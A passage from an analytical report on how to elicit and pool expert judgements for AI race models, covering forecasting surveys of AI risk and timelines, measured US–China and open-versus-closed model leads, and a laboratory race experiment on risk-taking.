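| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
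| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each was between two and four times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. A ratio of two to four is evidence for the specialists, but not a reason to ignore the superforecasters.

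On climate technology, the specialists and the superforecasters both expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off. They thought machines would be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters thought 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also expected more change than the superforecasters on AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

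Two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

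The most important result for a race model is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on seed questions, and seeds like these would have favored neither the worried nor the unworried participants. Harder seeds about AI might not help much either, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Those indicators therefore could not show which side was right about extinction.

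### Disagreement inside the professions

The institute's next project follows the same people over time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and sends out a survey about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts:

- 119 people who work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks and other non-profit organisations
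- 76 computer scientists
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists.

A further 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

The experts' forecasts differed very little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed a lot. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be under 10%. Across all questions, differences between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

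A panel for an AI race model with one economist, one engineer, one policy researcher and one industry employee could look balanced and still represent only one side of the argument. It would be safer to identify the main positions and recruit people who hold each of them.

Forecasts also change over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. One question was about time horizons, the research organisation METR's measure of the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's first surveys, but here they expected faster progress. They also expected AGI slightly earlier,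 in 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely.

Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. When the survey opened, the longest task an AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours long, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

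*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the institute's next survey, conducted in May and June 2026, which was about harm. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters were again no less worried than the experts, though the threshold is far below extinction.

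The survey also had questions about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, on two assumptions about the speed of progress. The median expert's answers were:

| Chance of catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid case is closer to the input in Gan's race model than any general survey, because it holds the speed of progress fixed. The experts' 10% is well below the 75% that Gan borrowed, and below the 11.8% at which Gan's calibration stops working. The comparison is inexact because an AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and Gan's 18-month takeoff may be faster than the experts had in mind.

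Optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller accidents would frighten governments into acting before the death toll reached 10%. How governments respond to danger also bears on how much risk is acceptable.

### A question that measured something else

LEAP's organisers had to correct their report of one of the panel's most quoted results. They had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030.

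A forecast of how a panel will vote is different from the probability of the outcome. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. Another who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%. The organisers changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but nobody can know how many respondents read the question that way, and at least one later said that he had not.

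The wording was sensible because a vote gives a definite result that the organisers can use to score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Acceptable risk is even harder to score because nobody will ever observe it directly, so an elicitor may be tempted to ask what the other specialists will say. The solution is to ask respondents for both their own view and their prediction of the others' answers, and to keep the two separate. The critic also objected that the "slow" scenario already described very capable AI, which may have raised respondents' idea of normal progress. Describing a "cautious" government to the panel could distort answers about acceptable risk in the same way.

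### Whose acceptable risk?

In a race between countries, either company executives or government officials may make the decisions, and the two groups may accept different risks. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop on the government's role, with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Assuming that somebody in the US builds an AI by the end of 2035 that speeds up AI research tenfold, participants estimated the chance that the government would lead the project that builds the first such system. Leading the project meant deciding when to start and stop development and acquiring the result.

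On average, respondents put the chance that the government would lead at 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, though with groups this small one or two people could account for the gap. If the government did lead, the policy experts put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project at 53%, and the forecasters put it at 40%. An analyst could run a race model once with the level of risk that company executives would accept and once with the level that officials would accept, and give the second run a weight of 34%.

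SaferAI's approach leaves open what a range means for the probability of a one-off event, but the workshop's organisers found a practical answer. They told participants to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information and the best ways of interpreting it, and to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain this forecaster's answer. Participants practised by guessing forecasts published on Metaculus, a prediction website, with a range for each. The definition would work equally well for the chance of disaster in a race.

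The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, but the final forecasts stayed close to the initial ones, which explained 90% of the variation in them. The average width of the ranges hardly changed, going from 49 to 50 percentage points. Live conversation therefore did little more than the tournament's comment threads to bring forecasts closer together. It did correct mistakes. Several participants had at first missed that the question about military control assumed a government-led project, which made their early answers invalid. For a race panel, discussion is probably worth the time mainly because it exposes such misunderstandings.

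### Disagreements about facts and about values

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk from a catalogue maintained at MIT. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

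One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush AI development to gain an advantage and release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations carried on as they were, and about 7% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. This reduction of about ten percentage points seems to be half of what is needed to work out how much time a given gain in safety takes. The study did not ask for the other half, which is how long the efforts would take. The researchers also described those efforts only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

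Saeri and colleagues separate three kinds of disagreement:

- Experts disagreed about who is exposed to each risk. The researchers regard this as mostly a dispute about facts, which better evidence could settle.
- Disagreement about who is responsible for each risk was mostly about values, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplies computing power. More data would not settle it.
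- On severity, experts agreed fairly well about the typical harm and sharply disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe.

The study did not test these interpretations by the researchers, for instance by giving experts new evidence to see which ratings changed. The distinction is still useful for a race model, because how much risk a government would accept is a question of fact, while how much it *ought* to accept is a question of value. Averaging a hawk's and a dove's answers to the second question does not bring the result closer to a truth that both are trying to estimate. If some panellists answer the factual question and others the moral one, part of the spread in their answers will come from their own politics but will look like uncertainty about the government.

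Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe is the hardest to handle, because race models need that probability and there is the least historical evidence for estimating it. Even when two experts agree that the likely harm is "substantial", one may give the worst case a probability many times higher than the other does. Lohn's suggestion of asking for judgements in forms other than probabilities may suit such cases better.

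### What separates the groups

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, while specialists tend to begin with a mechanism, such as how an AI might escape control. Base rates work well when the world changes slowly, which is why the simple rules did well in the tournament, and they gave too little warning of the jump in AI test scores. They also require a choice of comparison. Organisers of the workshop on the US government collected 35 past American technologies and worked out how often the government had led the project:

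| Comparison group | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Very expensive projects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

Giving every group the same weight produced an estimate of 59%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts slightly after seeing the data, and the final average stayed at 34%. A forecaster choosing between 23% and 78% has to decide which features of AI make a government take charge, which is an argument about mechanisms. There are even fewer cases of races between states, so a base rate for acceptable risk would depend almost entirely on which cases count as similar.

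Experts also differ in their access to unreleased systems. Employees of an AI company may know what its next model can do months before anyone else, which matters a great deal for estimating the lead. LEAP can't show how much this changes forecasts, because its industry group mixes 20 people from leading companies with 56 from elsewhere. A panel could ask each expert whether they have used an unreleased model in the past three months and report the two groups' forecasts separately.

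People with inside information often have a commercial interest too. Murphy and colleagues contrast the median expert with the heads of leading AI companies, who forecast human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. The executives see more than outsiders do, but they also gain if investors believe them, and their forecasts alone are not enough to tell which explains the gap. In an elicitation about the size of a lead, a company that wants lighter regulation would gain if officials thought a foreign rival was close behind. Policy experts who have worked in defence or intelligence may overrate the role those agencies will play, though they may also understand the agencies better.

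Finally, the people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. For the MIT-based study, the researchers invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may worry about AI more than their peers do. Of the 26 people invited to the workshop on the US government, 11 came.

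A modest difference in willingness to join a panel can greatly change its result. Suppose 30 of every 100 specialists in a field put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the other 70 put it at 1%. If the worried ones are three times as likely to accept an invitation, they will make up 56% of the panel, and its median will be 10% although the field's is 1%. Organisers could check for this by asking everyone who declines the invitation one question that takes a minute to answer. Readers also have to notice which group a number came from. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a "roughly" 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is the specialists' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

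### The missing officials

No published elicitation appears to have asked serving officials, whose views the model depends on, how much risk their own government would accept to win a race. The workshop's policy experts had experience in the Department of Defense, the CIA and other agencies, but the organisers describe it as prior experience, and their search for participants covered former officials. LEAP's policy group comes mostly from outside government. Saeri and colleagues recruited from government, so some of their 272 experts were probably serving officials, but the experts rated AI risks in general, and the study reports only combined results.

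Serving officials would have good reasons to refuse to say how much risk their governments would accept. Naming any figure, even 5%, means saying that their government would gamble with its citizens' lives. Even willing officials may not be honest, because a follower gains if the leader underestimates the risk the follower would accept. Researchers would therefore need to check their answers against how their governments behave.

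Former officials are freer to talk, but their knowledge goes out of date and they may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues. Another option is to ask forecasters about observable actions. In LEAP's 2026 survey on harm, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as a restriction on a first release because Anthropic had already released them. A series of such questions could show which forecasters understand how governments treat AI risk, if the wording covers the actions that matter.

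### Two camps in the two-team model

Suppose half of a panel puts the follower's acceptable risk, r, at 0.3 and the other half puts it at 0.9, and that the lead divided by the price of safety, L/t, is 0.2. The chance of disaster in the two-team model is 1 − 0.2/r, which is 33% for the first group and 78% for the second. As with the earlier pair of experts, the result depends on how the analyst pools the answers.

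| Method | Value of r | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average r, then run the model | 0.6 | 67% |
| Take the geometric mean of r, then run the model | 0.52 | 62% |
| Run the model for each camp, then average | 0.3 and 0.9 | 56% |
| Take the median, with one extra expert in the first camp | 0.3 | 33% |
| Take the median, with one extra expert in the second camp | 0.9 | 78% |

Averaging r before running the model overstates the danger because the risk climbs quickly at low values of r and then levels off. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 33 percentage points, and going from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 11, so the risk at the middle value is nearly as high as at the reckless one. Averaging the lead first can understate the danger. If r is 0.5 and the experts are split between values of 0.1 and 0.9 for L/t, the two runs give risks of 80% and 0%, which average 40%. Averaging the inputs gives an L/t of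 0.5, at which the lead is large enough for total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Medians did well in the tournament, and LEAP reports them too, but they are a poor choice when a panel splits into two camps. In the example, the median can move by 44 percentage points if one person declines the invitation.

Even the 56% applies only if the leader finds out which camp is right before it chooses its safety level. Suppose instead that the leader must choose first and thinks each camp equally likely to be right. If it sets its safety at 0.67, the highest level that a follower with an r of 0.3 would leave unchallenged, the chance of disaster against that follower is 33%. A follower with an r of 0.9 would overtake it with a safety just under 0.47, for a 53% chance of disaster. The average is 43%, and the leader loses half the time. If it sets its safety at 0.22, it always wins, but the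 chance of disaster is 78% whichever camp is right.

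## Measured AI leads and how long a lead lasts

The lead has more data behind it than any other input to a race model. Several organisations test the main AI models on the same tasks and publish the scores, so anyone can work out who was ahead on a given day and for how long. But the scores mostly cover AI models already on sale, while the input to a race model is the lead between particular rivals when the race ends. Experts have to use judgement to estimate that lead from the scores.

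### How long one model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

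The median becomes a forecast if leaders lose their place at a constant rate. Half are gone after seven weeks and three quarters after 14, so after w weeks

chance of still leading = 2^(−w/7)

After 26 weeks that comes to about 8%.

The constant rate doesn't fit the record very well. It implies that leads last ten weeks on average and that a quarter last longer than 14. The 16 leads that ended by June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus's, averaged seven weeks. None passed 14, which would have only about a 1% chance of happening if the rate were constant. A leader seems more likely to be overtaken the longer it has led, probably because each rival releases a new model every few months. For a single model in today's market, 8% is therefore likely to be too high.

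Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Some leads would be longer if it counted only larger differences.

### Companies and countries

When a new model takes the lead, it often comes from the company that already held it. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led for a combined 28 weeks, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them in March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead in April with o3 and kept it with three more models until November, a run of 31 weeks. OpenAI led for at least 26 weeks twice in 14 months, though no single model since GPT-4 has led that long.

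The US has held the lead for more than three years. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. In June 2026 the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Yet applying the seven-week figure to the race between the US and China would give the US a 92% chance of losing its lead within six months.

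The US led throughout the 39 months from March 2023 to June 2026, but this is weaker evidence that its lead will last than it looks. Even if the chance of losing the lead had been 7.7% a month, a run that long would happen about one time in 20. At that rate, the US would have a 63% chance of keeping its lead for another six months, so the record is compatible with any chance from 63% to near certainty. Experts can narrow this range by looking at the size of the lead.

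### Months, points and percentages

Epoch measures how many months the best Chinese model trails the best US model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the leading US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The more recent estimates cover different things:

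- Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, an average of four months behind closed ones in the first five months of 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.
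- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a gap of six to seven months on cyber skills in October 2026.
- According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article from November 2026, the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow from three to six months to as much as nine.

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their results don't establish that the cyber gap narrowed until July and then widened. AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking skill made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Early evidence comes from tests of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 beat the previous best open-weight model but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin,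 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's cyber skill has a large margin of error because it is based on a single test with 41 tasks.

Even for a single model, the gap depends on the test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a US model released five months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks, but did worse than one released seven months earlier in AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI put it about eight months behind on nine tests in five fields. Two of those tests used questions that developers could not have trained on. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, which is almost twice as large on private tests.

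The measured gap also depends on the date chosen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), using a different index, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a US model released 3.4 months earlier. That is the gap on GLM-5.2's release day, when it is smallest. If no better open model appeared for two months, the gap would grow to 5.4 months.

Index points don't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI reported a gap of four months, or eight points, for open models. It also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. The unusually fast rise in early 2026 probably explains part of the difference. An expert who starts from the points could therefore give quite a different answer from one who starts from the months, even with the same data.

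Percentages are the least useful measure of a lead, because the zero point of an index is arbitrary and a small percentage can correspond to a long delay. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the US lead at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% in October. On Epoch's index the June gap was 5%, but the GPT-4 of March 2023, which is more than three years older than the June leaders, is only 22% behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, the best Chinese model was 28% behind in November, with 47 points against 65.

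### Whose lead, and over whom

Some of these figures measure the wrong lead for a given race. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within a point of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released a month and a half earlier. The lead is therefore at most 1.5 months in a race between those two companies, but several times longer in a race between countries.

Comparing released models also understates the US lead if US companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay from late 2026, adds two months for this to a measured gap of six to seven months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate. Company employees could give a better one, but they are often not free to share what they know.

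Labs can also lead in computing power. The essay cites a finding by IFP, a US think tank, that leading US labs have about 16 times as much of it as Chinese labs. On past trends, that advantage alone should be worth about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. An expert can use these figures to estimate how a change in chip supply would affect the lead, though past trends may not hold and the evidence on distillation is thin.

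The table applies the two-team formula from the start of the report to these leads. As in the first worked case, each cut of ten percentage points in the chance of disaster takes three months, and the rival would accept a 53% chance of disaster to win.

| What "lead" means | Months | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Anthropic, released models, June 2026 | 1.5 | 91% |
| Closed models over open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 | 75% |
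| US over China, released models, average for 2023–2025 | 7 | 56% |
| The same, plus two months for unreleased models | 9 | 44% |
| US over China if Chinese labs could not learn from US models | 13 | 19% |

These differences come from the choice of rivals and of what to count, and have little to do with errors in the tests. An elicitor therefore has to settle both choices before asking for a number.

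In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China before slowing down how large it had to be. Nobody had a clear answer. In the two-team formula, the leader can choose total safety without falling behind once its lead reaches t × r. That is 16 months in the example, and six if the rival would accept only a 20% risk. Better data on the lead could show whether the US has reached that threshold, but the threshold depends on t and r, which are harder to measure.

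### From today's lead to the lead at the finish

A seven-month gap today could be much larger or smaller by the time the race ends, for several reasons.

Theft could remove most of a lead overnight. If a rival copies the leader's model, the gap in capability drops to almost nothing, and afterwards depends on who has more computing power and better researchers. Experts can learn little about the risk of theft from past gaps, and security specialists may estimate it better than people who follow AI releases. Openly releasing a model has a similar effect, because labs that are behind can download it and build on it.

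Export controls and defences against distillation work more slowly. The US has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai (also called Zhipu) has delayed its releases as a result. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that rivals harvest by 90% to 99%. But ChinaTalk notes that users can still see much of a model's coding work, and that a grey market resells access to US models in China.

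Such measures can also widen a lead only so fast. If US progress stays steady, even a rival that stopped improving altogether would fall behind by only one month per month. Its lag would take half a year to grow from seven months to 13, or a year if it kept improving at half speed. New controls imposed near the end of a race would therefore add little to the lead.

AI that speeds up AI research could make months a misleading measure of a lead. Suppose the leader's AI triples the speed of its research, and a rival gets the same boost six months later. If each needs 12 more months of progress at the old speed after its boost to finish the race, the leader finishes in four months and the rival in ten. The lead is still six months on the calendar, but when the leader finishes, the rival is 14 months behind at the old speed, because it is still two months short of the boost. How much safety work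 the leader can do in those six months depends on whether AI speeds up that work too. If it does, six months of testing could achieve what used to take 18, but if safety work depends mainly on people, it would achieve no more than before.

The leader's caution may also shorten its lead less than the formula, which subtracts the full delay, assumes. ChinaTalk's essay argues that if US labs held back new models for six months to test them, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. If such a delay shortened the lead by only half as much as the formula assumes, the chance of disaster in the example would fall from 62.5% to 25% for a six-month lead. This applies only to safety measures that delay release. The essay accepts that limits on computing power or on automated research would lose the US a good part of its lead, and holding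 a model back from the public does not reduce dangers that arise inside the lab.

### A question with a date, a measure and a rule

Loose wording makes a forecast hard to score. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the US "on a major leaderboard". The explanation adds that the win must cover broad ability, survive routine updates and be large enough to affect how practitioners see the race, but it doesn't say how long the win must last or how to measure practitioners' views. In July 2026, Kimi K3 passed the leading US models on one company's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The explanation excludes narrow wins like this one, but a forecaster who read only the headline prediction could reasonably have counted it.

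A question that avoids these problems might be: "On 31 December 2027, how many months behind the best US model will the best Chinese model be on the Epoch Capabilities Index?" The rules for settling it would be:

1. Use the scores that Epoch publishes on 31 March 2028 for models that the public could use or download by 31 December 2027. A model belongs to the country where its developer has its headquarters.
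2. Take the highest Chinese score and find the first US model that scored more than one point higher. The answer is the number of months from that model's release to 31 December 2027.
3. If no US model scored more than one point higher, swap the countries and record the answer as a negative number. If neither country is more than one point ahead, the answer is zero.
4. If Epoch has stopped publishing the index, cancel the question.

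The three-month wait gives Epoch time to score late releases. The date is fixed because Epoch's scores shift slightly when it adds new tests. For 30 June 2026, using the scores Epoch published around then, the rules give a lead of 6.6 months. The Chinese score is 153.2, from Qwen3.7-Max, and the first US model to score more than a point higher was GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025. Without the one-point margin, the US model would be Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks earlier, and the lead would be 7.4 months.

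Experts could answer in the SaferAI study's four-question format, but their answers would cover only released models on a fixed date. To learn about the gap near the end of the race, the elicitor could then ask how it would differ on the day a US lab first has an AI that can do all its researchers' work, counting unreleased models. That answer may never be scorable, but asking for it as a change from the first answer would show which experts expect today's gap to last.

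### Short-term questions to use as seeds

AI leads provide plenty of seed questions for Cooke's method:

- For how many days will the model that tops Epoch's index today stay there?
- By how many points will the best open-weight model trail the best closed one in three months' time?
- How many months behind the leading US models will CAISI place the next Chinese model it assesses?
- How many steps of AISI's 32-step simulated network attack will the next leading open-weight model complete on average?
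- How many of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index will Chinese models hold at the end of the quarter?

One strong Chinese release could settle most of these questions at once, and an expert who happened to expect it would look well calibrated on all of them. Analysts should spread the seed questions over several months and include some that depend only on US companies, such as the first question. Scoring experts on the unreleased part of the lead would need help from the companies. A company could record under seal the date it first used a model internally, then reveal that date after the release.

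## An experimental AI race and how much risk a rival accepts

Test scores show who is ahead in AI, but no public data show how much a government wants to win or how much risk it would accept to do so. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which pairs of people raced for small sums of money, and from a role-playing game about governments and AI companies. Neither gives a figure for any real government, but together they show which questions an elicitor should ask.

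### One question in place of two

In the two-team model, a government's choices reveal only its acceptable risk, r = e/(1 + d). For example, r is 0.4 for a follower with e = 0.4 and d = 0 and for one with e = 0.8 and d = 1. If L/t is 0.2, both will overtake a leader whose safety is above 0.5. The separate values of e and d matter only when a government compares these outcomes with something outside the race, such as the trade it would lose by breaking a treaty.

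An elicitor can therefore ask a single question: "What chance of disaster would this government accept to win for sure instead of losing safely?" This also means the expert doesn't have to put a value on human extinction.

A follower's past behaviour can set limits on estimates of how much risk it accepts. If it tries to overtake when the leader's safety is 0.8 and L/t is 0.2, its acceptable risk must be above 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and if it holds back, at most 25%. But the analyst has to know how large the follower thought the lead was and how careful it thought the leader was being.

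### Who decides, what counts as winning, and who knows the odds

The question treats a government as one person. Suppose five senior officials would accept risks of up to 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If a majority decides, the government will accept up to 20%. If every official has a veto, it will accept only 5%, and if the boldest can act alone, 80%. An elicitor should ask who would make the decision before asking how much risk they would accept.

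People also mean different things by winning, such as building the first AI that surpasses human scientists, gaining an unmatched military advantage, or taking most of the market. "Losing safely" is just as vague, because the loser might remain independent or have to obey the winner. Two specialists who agree about the government could still answer 5% and 50% because they imagine different defeats.

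Finally, the question states the chance of disaster as if officials would know it, but they will act on an estimate that may be far too low. Suppose a government would accept a 15% risk, but its advisers underestimate every risk by a factor of four. It would then accept a true risk as high as 60%. An elicitor who asks only about acceptable risk would get 15% and expect a cautious rival. Also asking what chance of disaster the government thinks it faces would reveal the underestimate.

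### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) measured people's attitudes to risk and then had them play a race game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

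The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe also paid more in each round: 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a cap, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe a third of the time faced a 20% chance of a setback.

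Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, a standard measure of risk attitudes devised by the economists Eckel and Grossman. The safest gave 28 points whichever way the coin landed, and the riskiest gave either 2 or 70.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, but after the first round players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected the gambles, a standard test of how much risk a person accepts, to predict Unsafe choices in the race a few minutes later, but found no significant link.

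The researchers then added the group with a 10% cap, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. The cap may not explain the difference, because South Africans made up 69% of the new group and 23% of the group with the 60% cap, and the researchers ran the new group months later.

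### What falling behind did

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. In their simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the type of regression they had registered, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

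The paper takes its title from the finding that falling behind makes people take risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, who were a little more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead. Part of the difficulty is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start.

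The payments also gave players reasons to choose Unsafe that had little to do with their attitude to risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win, and even with the 90% cap it carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so average earnings rise to 99 points. The cap is therefore a poor measure of the risk of getting slightly ahead, which may be why players hardly responded to it.

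A player who expected to lose had even less reason to choose Safe, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Unsafe in eight rounds out of nine would lose the race but keep 16.6 points, compared with 5.4 for a player who always chose Safe. Some of the Unsafe play by people who were behind may therefore have been a sensible way to earn more money. In a real race, a disaster caused by either side's haste could harm both, so the experiment shows more about competitive pressure than about acceptable risk.

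### Acceptable risk that changes with the gap

The experiment still raises the possibility that a government would accept more risk when it is further behind its rival. It might refuse a 20% risk when the two are level but accept 60% when it is two years behind. Race models usually leave this out, and the two-team model gives each follower one value of r, whatever the gap.

Behaviour alone can't show whether r has changed, because a follower takes fewer precautions than the leader even when r is fixed. In the first worked case, with L/t at 0.2 and r at 0.53, the leader's safety is 0.375 and the follower's is 0.175. Fernández Domingos and Han measured risk attitudes only once, before the race, so their data can't show whether a player's behaviour changed because of attitude or circumstances. A new experiment could offer players the gambles again halfway through the race and compare the leaders'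 answers with the followers'.

The difference matters a lot for policy. The table shows the chance of disaster in the two-team model under three assumptions about the follower.

| L/t | r stays at 0.5 | r rises with the gap (0.25, 0.5, 1) | r falls with the gap (1, 0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 0% |

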